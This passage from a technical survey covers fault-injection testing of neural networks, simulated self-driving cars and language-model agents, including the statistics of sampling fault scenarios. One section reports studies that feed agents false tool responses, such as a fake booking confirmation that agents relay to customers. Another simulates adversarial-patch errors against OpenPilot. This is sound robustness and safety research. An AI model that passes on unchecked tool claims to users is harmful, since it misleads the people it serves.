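*EAST* (Tian et al., 2026), a method for testing AI systems that control robots, includes control runs in which the intervention changes nothing important. If such a run differs from the reference run, the injection program or the simulator caused the difference. Test equipment failures are also reported separately, so that a simulator crash is not counted as a robot crash.

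### Weight faults and activation faults

Because a wrong weight persists from one input to the next and a wrong activation does not, engineers have to inject the two differently.

Geissler, Qutub and colleagues applied this distinction in experiments on three image classifiers in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). For weight faults, they made 500 passes through 1,000 test images and kept the same fault throughout each pass. For activation faults, they made 100 passes and drew a new fault for every image. The weight experiment therefore had 500,000 classifications but only 500 fault configurations, while the activation experiment had 100,000 of each.

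One weight fault made ResNet-50 silently misclassify about 1.8% of the images it had previously classified correctly, and one activation fault made it misclassify about 1.3%. To save time, Geissler and colleagues inverted only the sign bit or one of the eight exponent bits. They never saw a fraction bit cause a misclassification, so the rate for a weight bit chosen at random from all 32 would be nearer 0.5%.

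The experiments tested range supervision, which compares activations with the smallest and largest values that occurred on training images. For weight faults, more than 99% of the silent misclassifications involved an activation outside this range, so a range check could detect nearly all of them. Geissler and colleagues treat errors that produce infinite or undefined numbers as a threat to availability rather than safety, because they assume the system has a fallback or can repeat the calculation in time. That assumption would not hold for the braking car, which takes 0.3 seconds to restart.

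To simulate one transient activation fault in a five-second drive with 20 images a second, engineers have to inject it in only one of the 100 control cycles. Drawing a new activation fault for every image, which makes sense when the images are unrelated, would put 100 faults into the run. A wrong weight, once injected, should stay in place for the rest of the run.

### Software, circuit model or hardware

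Engineers can inject a fault into the program that runs the network, a model of the processor's circuits, or the processor itself. Benso and Di Carlo describe the trade-offs. Injection into real hardware is the most realistic but is usually expensive and can reach only some locations. A circuit model gives access to every part, but the results are only as accurate as the model. Software injection is flexible but limited to the values that software can access.

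*ENFOR-SA* simulates a systolic array, a grid of small multiplying units that pass numbers to their neighbours in every clock cycle. The network runs in ordinary software, except for the one block of multiplications that contains the fault. A detailed circuit model of the array computes that block and returns the result to the software.

Simulating the first layer of ResNet-50 on a grid of 8 × 8 units took 5.86 seconds, compared with 76 minutes in a detailed simulation of the whole chip. The average speed-up across five grid sizes was 569-fold. Injection campaigns on ten networks took only 6% longer on average than with software injection alone.

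The two methods gave very different estimates of how often a transient fault changes the network's answer:

| Network | Software injection | Array model |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 9.95% | 0.91% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | 1.00% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.97% | 0.61% |
| Average of all ten networks | 2.98% | 0.55% |

Software injection gives higher figures because it leaves out masking inside the array, for example when the array multiplies a wrong weight by an activation of zero. It also ranks the networks differently. DeiT-T appears almost four times as vulnerable as MobileNetV2 in software but slightly less vulnerable in the array model, so a designer who relied on the software figures might protect the wrong network.

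Individual faults can also be worse than they would appear from software injection. Each unit in the array has a control bit that makes it take the number from the unit above. If this bit flips during a calculation, the error spreads down the whole column.

*ENFOR-SA* models only the array, not the rest of the chip. Changing a weight in software directly reproduces a flipped bit in the memory that stores the weights.

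Arlat and colleagues used a test bench to directly compare ways to reproduce physical faults. They bombarded chips with heavy ions, disturbed the signals on their pins, exposed them to electromagnetic interference, and altered the software. They compared the effects using the computers' own error detectors. If two methods cause similar errors, engineers can choose the more convenient one. Methods that cause different errors complement each other.

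Running a real driving computer with a simulated car avoids having to model the computer's processor, but takes longer. Yuan and Kurdahi assume two minutes of set-up and ten minutes of driving for each run. Engineers can save some of this time by using a circuit model to find which errors a fault produces, then injecting those errors into a faster simulation of the car.

### When a passed run is no evidence

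A run can pass because the fault never took effect. If a signal is stuck at 0 but would have been 0 throughout the run anyway, the system behaves exactly as it would without the fault. Ahn and colleagues report such cases separately in their results for 4,598 faults:

| Result | Share of faults |
|---|---|
| Safety mechanism raised an alarm | 65.87% |
| Dangerous and undetected | 9.86% |
| Injected, but nothing deviated | 14.98% |
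| Never took effect, because the signal already had the faulty value | 9.38% |

Faults without an effect belong in an estimate of how often a random fault causes harm, provided that the inputs represent normal use. But counting them understates how well the safety mechanisms work, because the mechanisms had nothing to detect. The mechanisms caught about 87% of the faults that were either detected or dangerous, compared with 66% when faults without an effect are included.

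Benso and Di Carlo give an example of how unsuitable inputs distort the result. A program has two branches of similar size, and the test input always leads to the same one. If engineers inject 1,000 faults at random locations, about half land in the branch that never runs. Calling these faults harmless would be a mistake, because another input could activate them.

A run can also pass because the outcome check cannot detect the failure. Suppose the braking car starts 60 m from the obstacle, and a frozen image delays braking until the car is 21 m away. It starts to brake after 1.95 seconds and hits the obstacle after 3.45 seconds, so a simulation that ends after three seconds records no collision.

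Arlat and colleagues note in their 1993 paper that when an experiment ends without the expected event, the event might have occurred later or not at all. They also describe errors that the system seems to tolerate without detecting them. Some unobserved mechanism may have removed such an error, or the error may still be hidden in the system when the observation ends.

One remedy is to test the check with a fault that should make it fail. If the simulated car passes with its brakes disconnected, the outcome check or the injection is broken. Ahn and colleagues recommend a similar test for safety mechanisms, which involves injecting an error, seeing whether the alarm goes off, and clearing both the error and the alarm before the campaign. If a mechanism were inactive, every fault would appear undetected. After they improved the inputs and the set-up, the share of faults detected in the same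 part of the chip rose from 42.81% to 65.87%.

### Faults in tests of language-model agents

Researchers also inject faults into language-model agents, programs in which a language model uses tools, such as a booking system, to carry out a task. Each tool response influences what the agent does next, so the agent and its tools form a closed loop. A fault can therefore change what the agent sees later in the run.

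In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined what evidence supports the claim that an agent relied on false information despite seeing proof that it was false. They injected a fault into a task only if the same agent had already solved that task without the fault. The fault took effect in 1,189 of 1,191 runs, but many of these runs could not support the claim.

In one type of fault, an airline's booking tool reports that it has changed a reservation when it has not. An agent can discover this by looking up the reservation. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false report, for example by telling the customer that the flight had been changed. In 57 of the 101, it never saw the unchanged reservation, and in another 27 it saw the reservation only after relying on the report. The agent ignored evidence it already had in only the remaining 17 runs.

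One agent, based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, relied on the false report in every run but never saw the unchanged reservation. Its 100% failure rate shows that it does not check such reports, but not how it would respond to contrary evidence. A single run is also not enough to establish whether an agent sees the evidence in time. When He and colleagues repeated runs with the same agent, task and fault, the agent in 11 of 89 groups saw the evidence in time in some runs but not in others.

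They also found that automated outcome checks can mistake the fault for the agent's reaction to it. One language model used as a judge received the agent's log and a description of the fault. It reported that the agent had relied on the false information in 16 of 20 faulty runs where human reviewers found that it had not. It made this mistake in only 5 of 32 runs without a fault.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) makes runs more comparable by controlling the tools' responses. It records every response in a reference run, then replays them to matching requests in the faulty run, changing exactly one. If the agent then makes a request that it did not make in the reference run, *AgentCheck* uses the real tool, and from that point on the two runs may differ in more than the injected fault.

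Mazumder and Lia repeated 36 of their 120 scenarios with the same recorded responses and got identical results. They conclude that differences between runs come from the fault, not noise. The identical results are good evidence against frequent variation, but the test could have missed rare variation. If 3% of scenarios changed on repetition, a test of 36 would still show no change about a third of the time.

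The program can also test a remedy against the same fault. For an agent based on Llama 3.3, automatically retrying a failed request raised the number of passes from 3 to 10 out of 10 when a tool timed out, but the number fell from 4 to 3 when a tool returned outdated data.

The timeout affected only one request, so the repeated request received a normal response. The improvement applies to a transient fault. If the tool stayed unavailable, the second request would time out too. Testing how the agent reacts to that would require a scenario with a longer duration. Mazumder and Lia caution that a confirmed fix applies to one fault in one scenario and does not certify that the agent is safe.

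## Sampling when there are too many scenarios to run

ResNet8 is a small neural network that sorts photographs into ten classes. There are 9,437,184 ways to invert a single bit in its activations, and Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) tested all of them in *TreeFI*. Engineers cannot do this for a large network, or for a car whose faults can start at any moment. They can instead run a random sample of the faults and estimate what share cause a failure, as pollsters estimate a vote from a few thousand interviews.

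### How many runs one overall rate needs

Experimenters had long injected random subsets of faults without calculating how far to trust the results, as Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009) noted in *Statistical Fault Injection*. Their formula gives the number of runs needed for a chosen precision:

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t²p(1 − p)))

- N is the number of possible faults.
- n is the number of faults to inject.
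- p is the share of all faults that cause a failure.
- e is the margin of error, the largest acceptable gap between the estimate and the true share.
- t depends on the confidence level. It is 1.96 for 95% and 2.58 for 99%.

The formula comes from the way random samples vary. If engineers repeated a campaign of n runs many times, the measured share of failures would scatter around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Sampling without repeats from a finite list reduces the scatter by a factor of √((N − n)/(N − 1)), which reaches zero when the sample includes every fault. For large samples the scatter follows a bell curve, and t is the number of standard deviations on either side that covers 95% or 99% of campaigns. The margin is therefore

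e = t × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1))

and solving this for n gives the formula.

Engineers do not know p, since it is what they want to measure. Setting p = 0.5 is safe because it makes p(1 − p) as large as possible, so the sample is big enough whatever the true rate. For the ResNet8 faults, with a margin of one percentage point and 99% confidence, t²p(1 − p) is 1.664 and e²(N − 1) is 943.7. The formula gives 9,437,184 / (1 + 567.1), or about 16,600 runs. An infinitely long list of faults would need only 16,641, so the size of the network hardly changes the number of runs needed.

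But a margin of one percentage point is too coarse for rare failures. In *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues studied ResNet-20, whose weights can have 17,174,144 different stuck-at faults. Injecting all of them took 37 days and showed that 1.16% cause wrong predictions. An estimate with a margin of one point could put that rate anywhere between about 0.2% and 2.2%. If p is set to 0.5, a margin of 0.1 points takes 1,517,100 runs, and a margin of 0.01 points takes 15,567,517, or 91% of all the faults.

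Assuming p = 0.5 greatly increases the number of runs required when the true rate is near 1%. Ruospo and colleagues therefore start with a small sample and put the observed rate into the formula. In one example, 670 runs gave a rate of 1.32%, and 206 more brought the margin of error below one percentage point. For a margin of 0.1 percentage points, their method needed 69,959 runs on average instead of 1.5 million.

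### Separate rates for layers and bits

A designer cannot tell from an overall rate which layer or which bits to protect. Sorting the runs of one campaign by layer can leave too few runs in some layers for a reliable comparison, as Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023) show in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*. Of the 16,625 runs that the formula requires for ResNet-20 as a whole, only 27 fall in the first layer. With 27 runs and p = 0.5, the margin for that layer is about 25 points.

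Each rate needs its own sample. ResNet-20 has 20 layers and 32 bits per weight, so estimating a rate for every bit position in every layer takes 640 samples. Sampling saves little when the groups are small. For example, the first layer has 432 weights, and each bit can be stuck at 0 or at 1, which makes 864 faults per bit position, and the formula requires a sample of 821.

| Sample drawn from | Runs | Average margin per layer, in points |
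|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 16,625 | 1.57 |
| Each layer | 307,650 | 0.19 |
| Each bit position in each layer | 4,885,760 | 0.06 |
| The same, with p estimated in advance | 207,837 | 0.08 |

For the last row, Ruospo and colleagues calculated how much inverting each bit changes the weights on average, and converted this average into a value of p between 0 and 0.5. Inverting the last fraction bit barely changes a weight, so its p is close to 0 and it needs few runs. This "data-aware" method assumes that bigger changes to a weight are more likely to cause wrong predictions. If p is too low for some bit because this assumption is wrong, the sample is too small for the stated margin of error.

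### TreeFI

The data-aware method treats all values in a layer alike, although inverting the same bit can affect them very differently. In the earlier example, inverting the highest exponent bit gave a weight of −0.5 an enormous magnitude, but the same inversion turns 0 into 2 and 3 into practically 0. Bires and colleagues built TreeFI to use these differences. It divides each layer's values into intervals and samples each interval separately, a technique called stratified sampling.

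1. **Collect the values.** TreeFI runs the network without faults and counts how often each activation value occurs in each layer.
2. **Find the intervals.** For each layer and bit position, a regression tree splits the range of values wherever the effect of inverting the bit changes markedly. It considers only the change in the number itself, so this step needs no faulty runs. The trees in the tests produced at most about 15 intervals each.
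3. **Score the risk.** Each interval gets a score r between 0 and 1, which serves as a guess at how often the inverted bit will change the network's answer.
4. **Allocate the runs.** An interval that contains a share W of the layer's values gets a number of runs proportional to W√(r(1 − r)).
5. **Inject and reweight.** TreeFI measures the failure rate in each interval, multiplies it by W and adds up the results.

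The score compares the average size of the change with the largest value that the layer produces without faults. In the main experiments, a change ten times as large as that value gives r = 0.5. If the largest normal value is 5, a change of 50 scores 0.5, a change of 2 scores about 0.06 and a change of 10³⁸ scores almost 1. The factor √(r(1 − r)) is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with probability r. It is largest at r = 0.5 and zero at r = 0 and r = 1, so TreeFI uses few runs on flips that are almost certainly harmless or almost certainly harmful.

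Suppose 80% of a layer's values lie in an interval with r = 0.1 and 20% in one with r = 0.5. Runs are split between the intervals in the ratio 0.8 × 0.3 to 0.2 × 0.5, so out of 340 runs the first gets 240 and the second 100. If 12 runs in the first and 50 in the second change the network's answer, the interval rates are 5% and 50%. The layer's rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%. Dividing the 62 failures by 340 runs would give 18%, which is too high because the riskier interval is overrepresented in the sample.

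Because Bires and colleagues had injected every fault in ResNet8's activations, they could compare the estimates with the true rates. TreeFI identified the same most vulnerable bits and layers as the exhaustive injection, and its average errors stayed within the one-point target. It needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, while the data-aware method needed 740,354 injections and just over seven hours. TreeFI's total is about twice what a single overall rate needs, but it yields a rate for each bit position in each layer. The saving was smaller for faults in ResNet8's weights, which vary less than activations, where TreeFI needed 79,426 injections instead of 753,050.

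A bad risk score can undo the saving. Bires and colleagues tried 88 settings of the scoring formula, and 28 of them missed the one-point target for at least one combination of layer and bit. Nearly all the settings that made the score rise sharply from 0 to 1 failed, because they concentrated the runs on too few intervals.

TreeFI has been shown to work only for single inverted bits in 32-bit numbers. Its creators expect it to extend to other formats but have not tested this. Injecting every fault was impractical for the larger image classifiers in their experiments, so they could compare TreeFI only with other sampling methods there. The margin of error also covers only random sampling error. TreeFI injects faults in software, which can greatly overstate failure rates, as the comparison with *ENFOR-SA*'s circuit model showed, and more software runs would not correct this.

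### When no run fails

Suppose engineers simulate 300 random camera freezes and the braking car never hits the obstacle. The formula for the margin is useless here because the measured rate p is 0, which makes p(1 − p) and the margin 0 as well, even though 300 runs can't establish that the true rate is exactly 0.

A better calculation uses the probability of passing every run by luck. If each run fails with probability p, n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, as *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (2010) explains. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided n is above 30. For 300 runs without a failure, the bound is 1%. If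 the true failure rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such campaigns would have no failures.

The 0.2-second freeze from the earlier example causes a collision only if it starts in the last 0.05 seconds before the car would have braked. If freezes are equally likely to start at any moment in a ten-second approach, each run has a 0.05 / 10 = 0.5% chance of hitting that window. The probability that all 300 runs miss it is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. Reducing that probability to 5% takes 598 runs.

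The campaign's conclusion that at most 1% of freezes cause a collision is correct even in the 22% of cases where it finds none, because the true figure is 0.5%. But this bound applies to the average over all freezes, whereas the proofs described earlier establish that no scenario in a set fails. The car still crashes every time the freeze starts in the harmful window. Likewise, ResNet-20's failure rate is only 1.16%, but that amounts to about 199,000 different faults that cause wrong predictions.

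If only the start of the freeze varies, evenly spaced runs do better than random ones. With 200 start times 0.05 seconds apart, at least one will fall in the window. But if engineers also want to try 200 speeds, 200 freeze lengths and 200 braking strengths in every combination, they need 1.6 billion runs. The main advantage of random sampling is that the 3/n bound stays the same however many quantities vary.

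The bound requires independent runs. If a deterministic simulator runs each of 30 scenarios ten times, the engineers have 30 independent results, not 300, and the bound is 10%.

They also have to draw the scenarios with the probabilities that apply on the road. Suppose an overloaded processor makes the camera freeze ten times as often per second just before braking, when the obstacle fills much of the image. The harmful window then accounts for about 4.8% of real freezes. A campaign with evenly distributed onsets would still have a 22% chance of passing, and if it passed, its engineers would report a bound of 1%. A fault that the sampling procedure can never draw does not affect the bound, however dangerous it is.

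### Importance sampling

Random sampling wastes most of its runs on freezes far from the obstacle. Importance sampling draws the suspicious scenarios more often than they occur in reality, then corrects for this in the calculation. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the estimate as

P = (1/n) × Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the runs that fail

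Engineers weight each failure by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability density of scenario x in reality and q(x) is the density with which they draw it. A failure in a scenario drawn at ten times its real density therefore counts as one tenth of a failure.

For the braking car, the engineers might draw all 300 onsets from the last second before braking instead of from the whole ten seconds. The harmful window is 5% of that second, so they can expect about 15 collisions, and the chance of seeing none is about one in five million. Each onset in that second is ten times as likely to be drawn as it is to occur in reality, so each collision gets a weight of 0.1. With 15 collisions, the estimate is 15 × 0.1 / 300 = 0.5%, which is the correct rate.

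This works only if the engineers sample every onset time at which a freeze could cause a collision. If, for example, a freeze six seconds before braking is also harmful, these 300 runs cannot reveal it and the estimate is too low. Corso and colleagues state that q must be above zero wherever a failure is possible. The engineers could meet this condition by drawing half of the onsets from the last second and half from all ten. A collision from an onset in the last second would then count as about 0.18, and a collision from an earlier onset would count as 2.

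Large weights are a warning sign that the estimate from a single campaign may be unreliable. If a dangerous scenario is 100 times less likely in the sample than in reality, most campaigns never draw it and underestimate the risk. The occasional campaign that does draw it gives it a weight of 100 and overestimates the risk. The estimates are correct on average across campaigns, but the engineers run only one. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) makes the same point about small campaigns and proposes estimates with guarantees for a limited number of runs.

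The ideal q would draw only failures, each in proportion to its real probability, and would give an estimate with no random error. But constructing it requires the failure probability that engineers are trying to estimate. Practical methods approximate it in stages, first learning which scenarios come close to failure and then sampling more of those.

### Searching for failures

Many programs search for failures without estimating how likely they are. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A program designed for one task can give badly misleading results when used for another.

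Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulation another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and noise distorts the position at which the truck perceives it. This is sensor error rather than a broken part, but counting failures works the same way. They compared random noise with two search methods:

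| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing (AST) | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) | 300 | 3.1% |

AST uses reinforcement learning to train a program to choose the noise at each moment. The reward is higher for likelier noise and lower if the run ends without a collision. DiFS trains a generative model on noise sequences, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, and retrains the model on those.

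All three rows describe the same truck in the same manoeuvre. The 94.6% and 3.1% differ because they measure how good each program has become at causing collisions, not the truck's collision rate. Only the first row supports a statement about that rate. By the 3/n rule, its 2,000 runs without a collision give an upper bound of 0.15% for this manoeuvre and this noise model. Getting a rate from the other two rows would require weighting each collision by p/q, but Warner and colleagues report only the unweighted shares. The weights for AST would probably be tiny, because its noise sequences were far less likely under the noise model than those of DiFS.

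The searches found collisions that 26 hours of random simulation had missed, and a designer can learn from each of them. In four of the nine DiFS collisions, the truck would have had to brake harder than it can to avoid the other vehicle. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. The AST program also caused a collision in all 100 runs when the other vehicle cut in 5 m closer, and in all 100 when it cut in 5 m further away, so the weakness does not depend on one exact distance.

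Search can miss some kinds of failure too. The failures AST found largely followed a single pattern, and *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes this as a general tendency of programs that look for individual failures. A designer who repairs that one weakness may leave others in place. A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, because the 3/n rule applies to scenarios drawn at random, not to those selected by a search program.

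### One failure in a billion hours

Life-critical systems often require failure rates far below any discussed so far. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that no practical amount of testing can confirm that a system meets a requirement such as a 10⁻⁹ probability that an aircraft's control system fails during a flight.

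The arithmetic is short. A system that fails at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour runs for a billion hours on average before it fails, or about 114,000 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher takes three billion hours without a failure, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. Even 10,000 copies running day and night would need 34 years. (Butler and Finelli's own example is ten times stricter, because they allow a probability of 10⁻⁹ for a flight of ten hours.)

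They also reject correcting each error as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. For one program, the trend suggested that engineers would have to remove 23 errors to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Engineers also cannot add together the hours from before and after a correction, because the corrected program is a new system. The same applies to a neural network retrained after a failed run.

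*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level but also states that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

Fault injection partly avoids the problem, because engineers do not have to wait for the fault to occur. Suppose the camera freezes once in 1,000 hours of driving, and freezes may cause at most 10⁻⁹ collisions per hour. Then at most one freeze in a million may end in a collision. Three million simulated freezes without a collision would support this with 95% confidence, and at a minute per run, 1,000 computers could finish them in about two days. The braking car would fail the test almost at once, since its collision rate of 0.5% is 5,000 times too high.

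The shortcut needs a reliable figure for how often the camera freezes and a realistic distribution of onsets, freeze lengths and driving conditions. It works for hardware faults because engineers can measure how often parts fail. Butler and Finelli were concerned with design errors, which have no such failure rate. Engineers also cannot inject an error they have not thought of.

Another shortcut is to multiply the failure rates of redundant parts, which, like the argument for the single-fault hypothesis, assumes that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli accept this assumption for hardware with separate housings and power supplies, but not for several versions of a program, because different programmers can make related mistakes. In their example, versions that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a thousand times the rate that multiplication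 gives. A test lasting 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and engineers could easily take that result as evidence that the versions fail independently.

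## What simulations of whole systems have found

A wrong output from a neural network may or may not cause an accident. The rest of the system can correct the error, be unaffected by it or make it worse, and engineers cannot tell which will happen by testing the network alone. To find out, researchers have injected faults into simulated cars and into language-model agents and recorded what the whole system does.

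### Which perception errors cause collisions

Nascimento and colleagues compared six kinds of perception error at one intersection. Their simulated car starts 250 m from the intersection and must cross a street where five other cars have the right of way and travel at up to 54 km/h. A simple controller predicts when the other cars will occupy the intersection and adjusts the car's speed to reach a gap between them. A run ends when the car has crossed, collided or stopped for good because it cannot find a gap.

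The 200 fault settings differ in the type of error, its details, its probability (from 1% to 50%) and whether it is permanent or intermittent. Each setting had about 50 runs. The results are odds ratios, meaning the odds of a collision in a given setting (runs with a collision divided by runs without) divided by the odds in the reference runs. About 1.3% of reference runs ended in a collision, and at that rate an odds ratio of 5 means a collision rate nearly five times as high. The collision rates below are calculated from the odds ratios.

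| Perception error | Odds ratio | Collision rate | Loss of distance to nearest car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed car | 5.20 | 6.3% | 1.42 m |
| Blind region | 4.92 | 6.0% | 1.85 m |
| Rotated positions | 2.52 | 3.2% | 1.72 m |
| Phantom car | 2.23 | 2.8% | 1.60 m |
| Delay | 1.81 | 2.3% | 1.11 m |
| Distances scaled by a random factor | 1.46 (not significant) | 1.9% | 1.52 m |

These averages combine very different results within each type of fault. A delay of 0.29 seconds did not significantly change the odds of a collision, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled them. Rotating the perceived positions by 25 degrees to the right gave an odds ratio of 7.23, while no rotation to the left had a significant effect. The odds ratio was 6.09 when the missed or phantom car was the first in the row, but 0.24 when it was the third, which means fewer collisions than with no fault. Nascimento and colleagues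 attribute such contrasts to the layout of the intersection and expect other starting positions to change them. The ranking in the table therefore depends partly on which delays, angles and cars they chose.

The odds ratios also understate how dangerous an error is once it occurs, because many runs in the fault settings had no error. The program either activated a permanent error at the start of a run or left it off for the whole run. The activation probabilities were 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%, each used in an equal number of runs, so the error was active in only about 18% of runs. The odds ratio for permanent errors was 3.86, which corresponds to a collision rate of about 4.8%. If the other 82% of runs were as safe as the reference runs, about one in five runs with an active permanent error ended in a collision.

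Scaling the distances had a less obvious effect. Collisions did not rise significantly, but the average smallest distance between the car and its nearest neighbour fell from 8.62 m to 7.10 m. Nascimento and colleagues interpret this as a latent risk that could lead to collisions in tighter traffic. Their data leave both findings uncertain. The reported error margins imply about nine collisions in fewer than 500 runs, compared with about six expected at the fault-free rate, so the study could easily have missed a real increase.

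The loss of distance may not be due to the errors at all. Across all six types of error, it was 1.62 m when the probability of an error was 1% and 1.77 m when it was 50%. For permanent errors it averaged 1.73 m, although only about 18% of those runs contained an error. If only the runs with errors had lost distance, they would have had to lose 1.73 / 0.18 = 9.6 m each, which is more than the 8.62 m available to lose. Something else must have differed between the reference runs and the others.

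The collision results look more reliable because the odds of a collision rose with the fault probability. At probabilities of 1% and 5%, the odds did not differ significantly from those in the reference runs, but at 50% the odds ratio was 8.53.

### From a flipped bit to a lane departure

Nascimento and colleagues start with an error in the vehicle's perception of traffic. To link a hardware fault to an accident, researchers also need to know whether the fault causes such an error, and which one. DriveFI, the injector described in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), was an early tool for tracing the effects of faults on vehicle behaviour. It set the outputs of software modules directly to extreme values, so researchers cannot tell from the hazards it found how often a flipped bit would produce such values.

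No single tool has replaced DriveFI, and the later tools that Nascimento and colleagues review inject faults at different points in the driving system. FADE corrupts camera and lidar data and uses a search program to guide the tests, while perception error models alter the car's list of surrounding objects.

Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*, start with the stored weights. They tested YOLOP, a network that finds lane lines in camera images. A controller calculates from the latest image how far the car is from the centre of its lane and sets the steering accordingly. Their method, TIARA, has two stages:

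1. **Static analysis.** The program flips the most significant bit of each of 7.94 million weights, one at a time. For every flip, the network processes three still images per driving scenario, and the program records how far the estimated lane centre moves.
2. **Dynamic evaluation.** For each scenario, the program takes the 1,000 faults with the largest errors and simulates a 23-second drive with each of them.

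The nine driving scenarios were a straight road, a winding road and a road on which another vehicle changes lanes, each by day, at night and in rain.

The first stage took about a third of a second per fault, compared with 13.3 seconds for a simulated drive. Simulating a drive for every fault in all nine scenarios would have taken about 264,000 hours, while TIARA took about 6,650, one fortieth as long. Hegde and colleagues report a 43-fold saving, which assumes 14.5 seconds per drive. The saving over random sampling is much smaller. In a comparison using 1,692 faults, TIARA skipped the 41% in layers it had found harmless, which cut the time from 56.4 to 33.2 hours.

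Faults in those 19 harmless layers never moved the estimated lane centre, in part because some of the layers serve other tasks, such as detecting objects. A fault in a layer that serves another task is masked only for lane-keeping. It might still cause a crash in a car that used the same network to avoid obstacles.

In the second stage, the car left its lane in two runs by day, three at night and up to nine in rain. Hegde and colleagues report this as 0.2% to 0.9% of the faults they simulated. In the other runs, the controller and the closed loop kept the car in its lane.

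Many of these masked faults still had visible effects. At night, when the other vehicle changed lanes, about 60% of the faults turned the steering wheel by more than 1.5 radians (86 degrees), compared with a maximum of 0.05 radians without a fault. In one drive, the estimated lane position suddenly went wrong after 6.75 seconds, and the controller turned the wheel 45 times as far as normal. The car was furthest off course at 9.15 seconds, but the controller's continued corrections limited the effect on its path. A check for lane departures alone would pass such a drive, even though a passenger might find it alarming.

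The 0.2% to 0.9% is a share of the worst-ranked faults, although the paper's conclusion presents it as a share of all possible faults. If all the other faults are harmless, only about one in a million of all possible faults makes the car leave its lane, even in rain. To check that assumption, Hegde and colleagues simulated 200 faults that had moved the lane centre only slightly and 200 that had not moved it at all, and the car drove almost normally. But even if the 400 were a random sample, by the 3/n rule 400 harmless results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.75%, or almost 60,000 of the 7.94 million faults. Faults that barely move the lane centre are unlikely to steer a car off the road, but the ranking used only three images, and the camera supplies 460 during a drive.

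The low speed also made the controller's task easier. At 12 km/h, the car moved only 17 cm between images. At 100 km/h it would move 1.4 m, and each wrong estimate would take it further off course before the next correction. Hegde and colleagues expect more failures at higher speeds. They ran a second test at 60 km/h, in which the car drifted sideways and an emergency function had to steer it back. Two of the high-ranked faults made the car leave its lane, but none of the low-ranked ones did.

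The researchers then repeated ten of the faults with the network on an Nvidia board and the controller on a separate computer. Two of these runs ended in a lane departure, the same number as in the simulation. This supports the simulation's treatment of timing and communication. It does not test whether real memory faults resemble the injected ones, because software still flipped the bits.

### Safeguards with and without their own sensors

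Cars usually have safeguards besides the controller, including emergency braking and a human driver. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested such safeguards with OpenPilot, software that keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead.

The faults imitate the effect of printed patches that an attacker places on the road or on the vehicle ahead. The program adds errors to the network's output instead of drawing the patches, and the size of the errors comes from earlier studies. One fault type makes the vehicle ahead seem further away, by 10 m at first and by 38 m once the true distance is below 20 m. A second changes the planned curvature of the car's path by 3%, and the third combines both errors. Two starting distances, six traffic situations and ten repeats make 120 runs per fault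 type, or 360 in all.

Without safeguards, all 360 faulty runs ended in an accident, either a collision or a lane departure. Accidents also occurred in 12 of the 120 fault-free runs, ten of them when the vehicle ahead suddenly braked to a stop. OpenPilot crashed in half of its fault-free runs in that situation, so many of the accidents in the corresponding faulty runs might have happened without the faults.

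Chen and colleagues then repeated the runs with different safeguards. The simulated driver reacts after 2.5 seconds. A command check blocks acceleration above 2 m/s² and braking above 3.5 m/s². The table gives the share of accidents that each combination prevented:

| Safeguards | Wrong distance | Wrong curvature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking with the corrupted data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
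| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver and command check | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Driver, command check and emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |

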